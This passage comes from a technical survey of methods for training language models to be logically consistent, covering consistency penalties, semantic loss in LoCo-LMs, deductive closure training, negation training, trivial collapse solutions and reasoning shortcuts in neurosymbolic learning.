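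PPCL added little to this. Simpler training on several templates matched or exceeded its Rouge-L scores on all four models. However, when the model only had to rank the possible answers, PPCL gave the best accuracy on Llama3.1-8B, both on average and on the worst template. Its effect was probably small because training on several templates had already reduced the divergence between them by a factor of two to five. PPCL improved on the other multi-template methods by a factor of at most 1.19, and this advantage disappeared on the test tasks.

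A badly chosen penalty weight does not seem to explain the result. On Qwen3-0.6B, raising the weight from 0.1 to 10 improved the worst-template score from 0.349 to 0.367 but lowered the average from 0.509 to 0.495. At a weight of 100, the average fell to 0.353.

Some of PPCL's weakness may come from how it batches examples rather than from its penalty. To compare templates, the version in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* puts all phrasings of a question in the same batch. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that this grouping hurts performance even without a penalty. The updates from different templates pointed in opposite directions for 57% to 64% of the model's parameters, so they partly cancelled out.

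Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, reached a similar result without using correct labels. Their method has the model answer a question under 4 to 15 templates and treats the majority answer as the label, skipping the question if no answer has a majority. A cross-entropy loss then trains the model to give that answer under every template. A second term reduces the divergence between the model's predictions under different templates, and its target is the predictions that favour the majority answer most confidently.

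They tested it on 11 datasets with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters. Agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen templates give the same answer. The table shows the average changes from the original model, in percentage points.

| Training | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise KL penalty only | −0.38 | +1.40 |
| Majority answer as label | +11.68 | +8.36 |
| Majority answer as label, divergence term | +11.62 | +8.94 |

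The pairwise penalty pulls the predictions from all templates towards their average, regardless of which is right, whereas training on the majority answer gives the model a definite target. Adding the divergence term did not change average agreement and raised F1 slightly, although Hejabi and colleagues write that the full method outperforms the version without it. They also note that the paper introducing the pairwise penalty reported a 14.6% relative gain in agreement when using a different model, so the penalty's failure here may not be general.

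A majority can also be wrong. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the full method raised agreement from 85.0% to 87.0% while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

A consistency penalty can still help when both inputs have labels. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) compared the penalty with ordinary training on altered copies of the same images. The paper proved that, in linear regression, a model trained with the penalty learns more from a given number of examples. The penalty also did better with a neural network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs.

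In a linear model, if an alteration changes only certain features of the input, the outputs can stay equal only when those features have no influence. A strong penalty removes that influence directly, so fewer parameters have to be learned from the labels. Training on labelled copies also reduces the influence, but may leave some where it helps the model fit errors in the labels. In language tasks there may be less influence to remove, because a network can't ignore wording in general. For example, replacing "larger" with "bigger" in a question should leave the answer unchanged, but replacing it with "smaller" should reverse it.

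## Fine-tuning language models on facts, negations and implications

The semantic loss needs a probability for every statement in a constraint, but a language model gives probabilities only for the next token. To use the loss, a researcher has to ask the model about each statement in a prompt and read a probability from its answer, as Calanzone and colleagues do when they fine-tune language models. In a second approach, the model writes out what follows from a statement and is then trained on the result as ordinary text.

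### Reading a belief from a prompt

A belief, as *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) defines it, is a proposition that the model considers true, whether or not it is correct. To read one, Calanzone and colleagues ask "Is an albatross a bird?" and take

p(the statement is true) = p(next token is "yes" | the question)

"True" or another affirmative word can replace "yes". The loss uses 1 minus the affirmative word's probability as the probability that the statement is false, so every other token counts towards "false", even one that doesn't answer the question. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) instead shows the model five labelled claims before the one in question, then rescales the probabilities of "true" and "false" so that they add up to 1. For example,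 if a model gives the affirmative word 0.3, the negative word 0.1 and everything else 0.6, the statement has a probability of 0.3 under the first method and 0.75 under the second.

The answer words in the prompt also affect how many statements a model appears to reject. Calanzone and colleagues tested LLaMa-2 7b, without any extra training, on 2,635 true statements. When the prompt asked for "yes" or "no", the model answered "yes" 1,188 times, "no" 6 times and gave an invalid answer 1,441 times. When the prompt asked for "true" or "false", it answered "true" 615 times and "false" 1,742 times, or for about two thirds of the statements.

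It is especially hard to infer what a model believes from its answers when it has had no instruction training. *Represented but misread* found that the base versions of Gemma 3 rarely answered with either of the two answer words, and that two other base models answered "False" to nearly every negated statement. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) also asks about neighbouring facts to try to get a more reliable estimate. It counts the model as having a structured belief only if those answers are also right.

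### From facts and rules to a loss

Calanzone and colleagues call their models LoCo-LMs, for "logically consistent language models". Most of their experiments use BeliefBank, a collection of true and false facts such as "an albatross is a bird", together with 2,224 general rules such as "if it is a bird, it can fly". Training has four steps:

1. **Grounding.** A program applies each general rule to each entity for which the training data contain the antecedent or the consequent. "If it is a bird, it can fly" becomes "if an albatross is a bird, an albatross can fly". The 1,072 training facts, which concern seven entities, yield 14,005 such ground rules.
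2. **Compilation.** A compiler turns each ground rule into a circuit, as described for the semantic loss. Compiling one rule and computing its loss takes 2.5 milliseconds.
3. **Prompting.** The model answers a question about each statement in the rule, and the circuit combines the resulting probabilities into the loss.
4. **Updating.** Gradient descent changes the model's parameters, or only the small added matrices of LoRA if the model is large.

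Write A and B for the two statements in a rule, and A′ and B′ for the sentences that negate them. The model's probabilities of "yes" for these four are a, b, a′ and b′. Calanzone and colleagues train on three constraints:

- **Negation:** exactly one of A and A′ is true.
- **Factual implication:** A has the truth value that the knowledge base records for it, and A → B.
- **Combined:** the factual implication holds, exactly one of A and A′ is true, and exactly one of B and B′ is true.

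The table gives the semantic loss for each one.

| Constraint | Loss if A is recorded as true | Loss if A is recorded as false |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | −log[a(1 − a′) + (1 − a)a′] | the same |
| Factual implication | −log a − log b | −log(1 − a) |
| Combined | −log a − log(1 − a′) − log b − log(1 − b′) | −log(1 − a) − log a′ − log[b(1 − b′) + (1 − b)b′] |

In the second row, the antecedent A is true, so the only valid assignment makes both statements true. Its probability is ab, so the loss is −log(ab) = −log a − log b, which is the cross-entropy for labelling both statements "true". If the knowledge base records A as false, B can have either value, so the probability is (1 − a)b + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a. The loss is then −log(1 − a), which is the cross-entropy for labelling A "false", and B gets no training signal.

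Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge the first case, calling it "a special kind of cross-entropy". With the factual implication, logic adds labels rather than a new kind of penalty. A program could apply the rules to the recorded facts, add every consequent that follows, and train on the longer list with the ordinary loss. The result would differ only in how often each fact counts, since a fact that appears in many ground rules enters the loss many times. The combined constraint also reduces to labels, four of them, when A is true. Only the negation terms for statements with no known truth value compare two of the model's answers without indicating which is right.

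*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024), an earlier version of the work, explains that the loss includes the recorded fact because the plain implication also holds when its antecedent is false, so training on the implication alone can make a model less factual. For the albatross, with probabilities of 0.9 for "is a bird" and 0.2 for "can fly", the plain semantic loss lowered the first and raised the second. The factual version has a loss of −ln 0.18 = 1.71, and its gradients for the two logits are −0.10 and −0.80, so gradient descent raises both probabilities.

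### The comparison on BeliefBank

Calanzone and colleagues first tested the method on Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. They divided the 1,072 training facts into 796 that can serve as antecedents and 276 that appear only as consequents. They trained a pair of models on only the antecedent facts, using cross-entropy for one and the semantic loss with the rules for the other. They trained further pairs on random samples of all the facts. The test set contained 12,636 facts about 85 other entities.

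ConCoRD, the third method in the comparison, revises Macaw's answers without changing its parameters. A separate network trained on sentence inference predicts which answers entail or contradict one another, and a solver then changes answers to remove the conflicts. In the table, implication consistency is 1 minus the conditional violation rate, and F1 measures factuality.

| Method | Training facts | F1, antecedents | F1, consequents | F1, all | Implication consistency |
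|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw, untrained | – | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ConCoRD | – | – | – | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Cross-entropy | antecedents | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss | antecedents | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cross-entropy | 5% of all | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Semantic loss | 5% of all | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Cross-entropy | 10% of all | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
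| Semantic loss | 10% of all | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Cross-entropy | 75% of all | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Semantic loss | 75% of all | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The widest gap is between the two models trained on antecedent facts. Training with cross-entropy made Macaw much worse, which Calanzone and colleagues attribute to class imbalance. Only about 10% of the facts are true, so a model that answered "false" to everything would be right about 90% of the time, but its F1 would be zero because it would never identify a true fact. The cross-entropy model in the table comes close, with an F1 of 0.03. Its consistency score of 0.72 is therefore based on the few antecedents that it still affirmed. Its global violation rate was probably very low.

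The 2024 version adds a second reason: cross-entropy on these facts teaches the model nothing about the consequents. The two models therefore received different information, since only the semantic loss used the rules, which determine which consequents are true. A fairer baseline would apply the rules first and then use cross-entropy on the original and derived facts together. The comparison has no such run, but the last two rows come close. A 75% sample of all the facts is about 804 facts, close to the 796 antecedents, and it includes consequents. Cross-entropy on that sample reached an F1 of 0.97 and a consistency of 0.98, practically the same as the semantic loss on antecedents and rules. The rules could therefore replace labels for the consequents when nobody has written them, but the loss brought no further gain once the labels existed.

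The results from the smaller samples fit this account. With 5% of the facts (about 54), the semantic loss did better on every measure. With 10%, it did better on consistency by 0.03 but slightly worse on F1. Calanzone and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between runs, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

ConCoRD also had less information than the LoCo-LM. It had no training on BeliefBank facts and had to infer the relations between statements, whereas the LoCo-LM trained on the same 2,224 general rules that the test applied to new entities. The comparison shows that a model can learn a known set of rules well enough to do without a solver, but not which method would do better on rules that neither had seen. The LoCo-LM was also faster, taking 2,405 seconds to answer the dataset compared with ConCoRD's 3,669.

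Calanzone and colleagues conjecture that the gains carried over to the 85 test entities because these resemble the training entities. The seven training entities are an albatross, an adder, an ant, an ape, a cypress, a daffodil and a computer. The test entities are all animals or plants, including sparrows, penguins, daisies and oaks, or groups of them, such as reptiles. A model could do well by learning that a sparrow has most of the properties of an albatross, without applying any rule to the sparrow. Calanzone and colleagues estimated the resemblance by comparing Macaw's vectors for the entities, but they warn that similar vectors may not mean similar properties.

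### LLaMa models and the choice of answer words

Calanzone and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMa-2 7b and LLaMa-3.1 8b. Each training batch used one of two sets of answer words. The test used four sets: "true"/"false", "yes"/"no", "correct"/"incorrect" and "right"/"wrong". The table gives averages over all four.

| Model | F1 on facts | Negation consistency | Implication consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
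| LLaMa-2 7b, untrained | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| LLaMa-2 7b, step-by-step prompt | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| LLaMa-2 70b, untrained | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| LLaMa-2 7b, cross-entropy | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| LLaMa-2 7b, combined constraint | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| LLaMa-3.1 8b, untrained | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| LLaMa-3.1 8b, combined constraint | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The combined constraint produced large gains on both models. After training for this task, the 7b model was more consistent than the 70b model, which had not been trained for it. The cross-entropy row is weak evidence against ordinary fine-tuning, because that model's F1 on the 1,072 facts it trained on was only 0.14, lower than before training. Macaw learned the same kind of facts almost perfectly with the same loss, so something evidently went wrong in the LLaMa run, perhaps the class imbalance or the training settings. A working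 baseline might have scored much higher.

Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 52.3 to 62.2 with the combined constraint and to 116.9 with cross-entropy. The first rise, about a fifth, is small by comparison, but it doesn't fully support Calanzone and colleagues' statement that their method does not harm fluency. For LLaMa-3.1 8b, perplexity didn't change.

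A third version of LLaMa-2 7b was trained only on the negation constraint, and its results show that a learned constraint can depend closely on the answer words.

| Answer words | Negation consistency, negation constraint only | Negation consistency, combined constraint |
|---|---|---|
| "true" / "false" | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| "yes" / "no" | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| "correct" / "incorrect" | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| "right" / "wrong" | 0.00 | 0.78 |

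With the last two pairs of words, the model trained on negation alone contradicted itself on almost every statement. Its F1 on facts was zero, so it affirmed no true statements. Reporting only the average over the four pairs, 0.48, would hide this failure. The combined constraint worked with all four pairs, perhaps because it also labels statements as true or false, which gives the model more to learn than how two answers relate.

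### Deductive closure training

Training a language model on a statement may not make the statement's consequences probable, but Akyürek and colleagues point out that the model can often infer them when the statement is in its prompt. For example, a model might give the wrong age for Charlie Chaplin at his death, but answer correctly when the prompt says that he lived from 1889 to 1977. Deductive closure training has the model make such inferences before training, then trains it on the results. The algorithm starts from seed statements, which can come from a trusted source or from the model itself.

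1. A prompt asks the model for statements that follow from the seed and for similar-looking statements that contradict it.
2. Optionally, the model checks each new statement against the seed and discards those whose relation to it is doubtful.
3. The model estimates the probability that each statement is true, including the seed, using the rescaled "true" and "false" described above.
4. A program selects the most probable assignment of truth values that respects every implication and contradiction.
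5. The model trains on the statements marked true, with the ordinary next-token loss.

Suppose the seed is "an albatross is a fish", to which the model gives a probability of 0.6. It derives "an albatross has gills" (0.2) and the contradictory "an albatross is a bird" (0.9). Taken separately, the most probable values are true, false and true, which are inconsistent because a fish has gills and is not a bird. Five of the eight possible assignments are consistent, and the most probable of these is false, false and true, at 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.29. The program therefore rejects the model's own seed and keeps only "an albatross is a bird" for training. If the seed came from a trusted source, the program would fix it as true and discard whatever conflicts with it.

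This selection uses the same products as the semantic loss. The five consistent assignments have a total probability of 0.41, and the semantic loss would raise that total regardless of how the model divided it among them. Deductive closure training instead uses the single most probable consistent assignment as training labels. It can therefore train the model to be fully confident in a mistake, but it doesn't need a compiled formula, and the model generates its own constraints.

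For tasks that ask whether a claim is true, the program also adds the rejected statements to the training data as questions with the answer "False".

Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the method raises the probability of a correct answer when two conditions hold. The model's seed answers are correct with probability at least p*, and seeing a correct, related answer multiplies the model's chance of answering a question correctly by at least 1/p* on average. For example, if seeds are right 80% of the time, the second condition requires a related correct answer to raise a 50% chance to at least 62.5%. The simplified version omits the consistency step, so the proof explains why a model can learn from its own text but not what consistency contributes.

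### What the generated statements added

All the experiments used Llama-2-7B. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims about well-known entities, the model generated its own seeds and received no correct labels except for four examples in the baseline's prompt.

| Training | Statements used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt with examples) | – | 71.7% |
| Seeds only | 93 | 80.0% |
| Implications and contradictions, no consistency step | 586 | 77.5% |
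| Implications and contradictions | 586 | 83.5% |
| The same, with the check in step 2 | 313 | 83.7% |

The full method gained about 12 points, but 8 of them came from training on the model's own 93 seeds. Akyürek and colleagues found no significant difference between the seeds-only model and the best one. When the model used generated statements without the consistency step, accuracy was significantly lower than the best result. Akyürek and colleagues also hand-checked 100 generated implications and contradictions from a related run and found that 74 were valid. The check in step 2 kept 33 of the 100, of which 27 were valid.

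A second test used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as "Zendaya grew up in the United States" and "Zendaya grew up in Scotland". Akyürek and colleagues count a pair as incoherent when the model labels both claims true. The middle column in this table is calculated from the accuracies in the paper, which doesn't report those values itself.

| Training | Both labelled true | Both labelled false | Both right |
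|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% |
| Seeds only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% |
| Contradictions only | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% |
| Implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% |

After training, the model labeled both claims in a pair "true" less often, but labeled both "false" more often. Labeling both "false" isn't a contradiction, since Zendaya could have grown up in a third country, but it is always an error because one claim in each pair is true. The model trained on contradictions has the best coherence score but gets no more pairs right than the one trained on seeds alone. Much of the apparent gain in coherence thus came from answering "false" more often. Still, the share of pairs labeled correctly rose by about 11 to 13 points in every version.

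Akyürek and colleagues also compared training with reasoning at test time, as Calanzone and colleagues did with ConCoRD. The model generated statements related to each unlabelled test claim, and training on them gave 84.5% accuracy. Adding implications and contradictions raised accuracy to 85.5% when they were checked, but lowered it to 80.3% when they were not. Using such a network of statements only to correct the model's answers, without training on it, gave 77.7%.

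The gains were larger, relative to the baselines, when the seeds contained new information. MQuAKE tests whether a model that has learned a fictitious change can answer questions that combine it with other facts. With ten such changes, a model fine-tuned on the changes alone answered 0.7% of the questions correctly, and one fine-tuned on their implications answered 20.0%. This rose to 41.7% when the model listed related facts and drew implications from them and the changes together. With 1,000 changes, the figures were 4.1%, 8.1% and 12.3%.

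In a hand-checked sample of these "implications", only 30% of those generated without related facts and 36% of those generated with them followed logically, though most of the rest were plausible. For example, from the fictitious claim that Chauncey Billups plays pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, the model inferred that he was born in Finland. Training on such guesses helped here because plausible connections score well on the test, but it would also add errors to a model that people rely on for facts.

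A stricter test is whether a model can recall a fact in reverse. A model trained on "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" often can't say who Karen Lawrence's child is. On a thousand parent–child pairs, accuracy on reversed questions rose from 2.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 48.3% with generated implications, while accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. For two sets of celebrity descriptions, reversed accuracy reached only 10.7% and 15.7%. The prompt for generating implications didn't mention reversals, and the model produced them for only some statements.

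### Training on implied facts since 2025

Several later methods also train on generated consequences. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) reports that adding implications written by GPT-4.1 to a training passage raised accuracy on the passage's content from 33.5% to 46.3%. Its method, SEAL, also uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for writing training texts that lead to better results. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) uses SEAL's prompt unchanged and trains on each passage plus up to 30 sequences generated from it.

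The form of the generated training text seems to matter. *New News* (Park, 2025) tested whether Qwen 2.5 models could use invented but plausible news. The models did much better with the news in the prompt than after simple fine-tuning on it. To close the gap, Park trained them on paraphrases, implications or question–answer pairs that they had generated from the news. The question–answer pairs brought a significant improvement. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) likewise expanded the training data with inferences that a model had drawn from its prompt, which improved performance on reversals and syllogisms. Ordinary fine-tuning already did better than chance on some syllogisms. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may produce "All X include Z" by association, but the same association gives wrong answers when "all"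 becomes "some".

Another method emphasizes consistency more than implications. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a model label a dataset, repairs labels that conflict, trains the model on part of the data and uses it to relabel the rest, then repeats the cycle. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), such methods have matched fine-tuning on correct labels. That paper defines coherence as the joint probability of a model's behaviours across many prompts, which is broader than logical consistency. In the paper's theory, success depends on both coherence and how well the pretrained model already approximates the source of the data.

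### Training on negations

Some training methods target negation specifically. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, trained BERT and RoBERTa models of 110 to 355 million parameters on two tasks built from Wikipedia. In one, the model predicts whether the next sentence will contain a negation. In the other, it decides whether a second sentence really follows the first, and in half the cases a program has added or removed a "not". For example, after "The computer screen stayed blank", "It didn't display any images" fits but "It displayed some images" does not.

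On CondaQA, a set of questions about passages with negations, accuracy improved by 1.8% to 9.1%. Consistency, the share of questions answered correctly for all four versions of a passage, improved unevenly. For the larger BERT, it rose from 3.6% before this training to 11.1% after the second task, but only to 4.9% after both tasks together. For the smaller BERT, it stayed between 2.7% and 3.6%. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises a much larger dataset from 2023, with about 400,000 sentences, as also showing that fine-tuning helps with negation without fully resolving the problem. The 2026 paper found that accuracy differed greatly between negations written as a prefix and the same negations written with "not", so training on one form may not be enough.

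Training on negations as text can even have the opposite of the intended effect. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on documents that flag a claim as false, and the models came to treat the claim as true. This is a concern for any method that trains on text containing false statements. Deductive closure training mostly avoids the problem by training on statements it has marked true, though for fact-checking it also trains on the others, as questions with the answer "False". A LoCo-LM trains only on the answer to a question about the negated statement. Whether either format prevents the effect is an open question.

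Researchers have trained only small models by current standards, with 770 million to 8 billion parameters, using explicit consistency constraints or deductive closure. Calanzone and colleagues included LLaMa-2 70b in their comparison but only prompted it. For larger systems, the recent evidence comes from methods that leave the parameters unchanged. Gu and Chen found that a different prompt had no significant effect on the consistency of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4-mini, and they leave it to future work whether training could close the gap without reducing accuracy. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) instead queries a model about a hypothesis and its negation and reconciles the two answers. This improved both models tested, mainly on questions where they had previously answered "unknown".

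## How a network can satisfy a constraint without learning what it says

Every kind of constraint has trivial solutions. A model can satisfy every implication by predicting that its antecedent is false, and it can answer paraphrases consistently by giving every question the same answer. Either strategy can bring a consistency loss close to zero without teaching the model anything about the statements involved.

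| Constraint | A trivial solution |
|---|---|
| Implication | "no" to every antecedent, or "yes" to every consequent |
| Paraphrase | the same answer to every question |
| Negation | "yes" to every plain statement, "no" to every negated one |
| Symmetry and transitivity in sentence inference | "neutral" for every pair |

Combining constraints removes some of these solutions. A model that answers "yes" to everything satisfies the paraphrase constraint but violates the negation constraint. However, a model that affirms every plain statement and denies every negated one satisfies both, along with any implication between two plain statements. It fails only when a plain statement implies a negated one, as in "if it is a bird, it is not a fish".

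### Three cases of collapse

The symmetry and transitivity losses of Li and colleagues moved BERT's predictions towards "neutral". In one training run, the share of caption pairs that BERT classified as neutral in both directions rose from 39% to 73%. The table shows the violation rates for the four transitivity rules before and after training with the losses.

| Rule | Global rate | Conditional rate |
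|---|---|---|
| entails, then entails → entails | 0.7% → 0.2% | 16.0% → 15.1% |
| entails, then contradicts → contradicts | 1.8% → 0.2% | 49.6% → 46.5% |
| neutral, then entails → does not contradict | 1.2% → 0.2% | 9.0% → 1.8% |
| neutral, then contradicts → does not entail | 1.0% → 0.1% | 9.3% → 4.8% |

For "entails, then contradicts", the global rate fell by almost nine tenths while the conditional rate hardly changed. Dividing the global rate by the conditional rate gives the share of triples in which the antecedent held, which was about 3.6% before and 0.4% after. BERT's predictions broke the rule less often mainly because the two predictions that trigger the rule occurred together less often. When they occurred, BERT's predictions still broke the rule almost half the time.

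The conditional rates fell much further for the two rules that start with "neutral", but this may not be evidence of learning. Those rules only forbid one label for the third pair, and "neutral" satisfies both. The other two rules require "entails" or "contradicts", so predicting "neutral" more often can't help once the antecedent holds. All four results therefore fit a network that just predicts "neutral" more often.

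The shift may still have been correct. Most randomly paired captions probably are neutral, which is why Li and colleagues expected the change. Since nobody labelled the pairs, the experiment can't show which of the abandoned predictions were mistakes. Many of them had already satisfied symmetry. The number of pairs that BERT classified as contradictory in both directions, as the constraint requires, fell from 10,712 to 4,025.

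Elazar and colleagues saw a more damaging collapse when they trained BERT to give paraphrases the same answer but left out its usual loss for filling in missing words. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8%, while accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. That is lower than the 24.4% achieved on the same relations by always naming the most common candidate, without using any information about individual entities.

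The consistency loss penalises different answers to "*Homeland* premiered on …" and "*Homeland* originally aired on …", but it has no term that compares the answer for *Homeland* with the answer for *Seinfeld*. BERT can therefore lower the loss by predicting the same TV network for every series. The usual loss prevents this because it trains BERT to fill in the right network for each series.

A model can also look more consistent because it has learned less. Elazar and colleagues tested versions of RoBERTa pretrained on different amounts of text. The version trained on one million tokens was the least accurate of the three but the most consistent, at 37.1%, compared with 29.8% for ten million tokens and 31.5% for a hundred million. It also had far fewer parameters, so the amount of text may not be the only cause.

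In the medical study by Sadanandan and Behzadan, MedGemma trained with only the KL penalty learned within one pass over the data to answer "yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. Its answers hardly differed between phrasings, but its accuracy fell to chance. If a radiologist asked whether a collapsed lung was present, and then whether it could be ruled out, the model would answer "yes" both times.

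### Labels, accuracy terms and conditional rates

Labels are the most direct remedy. Li and colleagues consider some labels necessary because, without them, their losses can push every prediction to "neutral". But labels constrain the network mainly on examples similar to the labelled ones. BERT's test accuracy barely changed, while its predictions on the captions changed greatly. Li and colleagues consider the roughly 7,000 neutral pairs in the SNLI and MultiNLI test sets far too few to represent the almost unlimited number of unrelated sentence pairs.

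Sadanandan and Behzadan's cross-entropy term kept accuracy above 80% throughout training. In preliminary runs, a lower weight on this term risked a partial collapse, and a higher one reduced the gain in consistency. The term needs a correct answer for every training question, so they could train only on questions with a known "yes" or "no". They therefore lost the main practical advantage of a consistency penalty, which is that it can use unlabelled data.

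Researchers can use conditional violation rates to detect a network that rejects antecedents, but not one that accepts every consequent. A network that answers "yes" to "is it an animal?" for every object never violates "if it is a bird, it is an animal", so both violation rates are zero. Researchers also need to measure accuracy on antecedents and consequents separately, and the share of examples in which the antecedent holds.

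### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can avoid all these collapses and get every training label right, but its outputs can still have the wrong meaning. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and Teso, 2023) analyses this problem, known as a reasoning shortcut. It covers systems in which a network predicts concepts from an input such as an image, and a logical rule derives the final label from those concepts. The training data often include only the final label.

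Suppose a lamp has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. A network classifies a photograph of each switch as "up" or "down", and the rule computes whether the lamp is on. The training data record only the state of the lamp.

| True positions | Intended predictions | Reversed predictions | Lamp, by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| up, up | up, up | down, down | off |
| up, down | up, down | down, up | on |
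| down, up | down, up | up, down | on |
| down, down | down, down | up, up | off |

The reversed predictions give the right lamp state in every row, so the loss is zero in both cases. More photographs of the same kind would not help. The error appears only when someone uses the predictions for another purpose, such as a second lamp that is on only when both switches are up. Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, likewise warn that networks that learn shortcuts perform poorly on data unlike the training data, and that their concepts mislead people who try to interpret them.

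Marconato and colleagues characterise shortcuts as unintended optima of the training objective, so better optimisation can't remove them. They trace them to four conditions, which concern the rule, the training data, the loss and the network's architecture. The lamp can illustrate all four:

- If the lamp were on only when both switches are up, the rule itself would exclude the reversed predictions.
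- Even that rule would not help if every training photograph showed two raised switches, because a network could then call every switch "up".
- The loss depends only on the lamp. A term for the switches, with a label for even one of them, would count against the reversed predictions.
- A network that classifies each switch separately can fit the four rows in two ways. A network that sees both photographs at once can choose between two answers in each row, which gives 2⁴ = 16 ways, only one of them intended.

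Each condition suggests a remedy. Marconato and colleagues analysed several of these remedies mathematically and in experiments, and concluded that shortcuts are difficult to deal with. Marconato and Teso discuss the limits of two remedies. The first, reconstruction, requires that a second network be able to rebuild the input from the predicted concepts. In the lamp example, this would exclude a network that predicts "up" for every switch, since that discards the information about position, but it would not exclude the reversed predictions, since they preserve that information.

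The second remedy is to label some of the concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) notes that one earlier solution needs dense annotation of many examples, which can be expensive. Its own method uses prototypes, or representative examples of each concept, and needs only a few labels. The paper reports very good results on a benchmark of difficult shortcut problems. Its mathematical argument assumes that the network's internal representations of a concept form clusters. If the network represents all raised switches similarly, for example, labeling one determines what the rest mean.

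*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the field, includes an impossibility result on bounding the risk of a shortcut. It also covers "awareness" strategies, which aim to make the network's probabilities show which concepts training has left undetermined. When the lamp is on, an aware network would give half its probability to "up, down" and half to "down, up".

The negation constraint for language models requires a model to label exactly one of a statement and its negation as true. As in the lamp example, a model that satisfies the constraint still satisfies it after reversing every answer, so training on negation alone cannot teach the model which of the two is true.

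### Why the semantic loss favours confident answers

The semantic loss cannot represent the aware network's answer. Because it treats the outputs as independent, it cannot express how two statements vary together. For "exactly one of A and B", with probabilities a and b, the constraint holds with probability

P = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b

The table compares three independent predictions with a joint distribution that assigns a probability to each combination directly.

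| Prediction | A only | B only | Both | Neither | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| a = 0.6, b = 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| a = 0.9, b = 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Joint: "one of them, unsure which" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No choice of a and b produces the joint distribution in the last row. If "both" has probability zero, then a or b must be zero, which makes "A only" or "B only" impossible as well.

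Gradient descent on this loss magnifies any initial difference between a and b. The derivative with respect to a is −(1 − 2b)/P, and with respect to b it is −(1 − 2a)/P. At a = b = 0.5 both are zero, but at a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 the loss raises a and lowers b. The only minima are a = 1, b = 0 and a = 0, b = 1. Because P equals 1/2 − 2(a − 1/2)(b − 1/2), any path between them passes through a point where P is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least 0.69. If the network initially gives slightly more probability to the wrong statement, the constraint alone will make it more confident in that statement.

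van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that this happens for constraints in general. Their main tool is the implicant, a set of truth values for some of the statements that guarantees the constraint whatever the others are. An independent prediction brings the semantic loss to zero only if it is certain about some statements, and those certain values form an implicant.

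The shortest implicants of "A implies B" are "not A" and "B", so a network can remain unsure about one statement only by becoming certain that A is false or that B is true. Every implicant of "exactly one of A and B" sets the truth value of both statements, so the network must become certain about both.

van Krieken and colleagues also study the shape of the loss. For independent predictions, it is convex (free of separate valleys) only when the constraint fixes the values of certain statements and says nothing about the rest. That amounts to ordinary labels. Their running example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps must not both be on. Its minima are connected, because a network can move from "only red" to "only green" through "neither". The minima are isolated points for "exactly one" and for a common benchmark task in which a network must recognise two digits from their sum.

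Van Krieken and colleagues minimised the semantic loss for the traffic light over 10,000 steps. As the theory predicts, the independent predictions ended with at least one lamp certainly off. Joint distributions over the four combinations ended more spread out, but also clustered near certainty about a single combination. Van Krieken and colleagues acknowledge that a more expressive model is not enough to make its uncertainty realistic. Adding a term that rewards high entropy counteracted the tendency towards certainty.

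Researchers have conjectured that the independence assumption also makes a network more likely to settle on a single reasoning shortcut, because the network cannot spread its probability over several.

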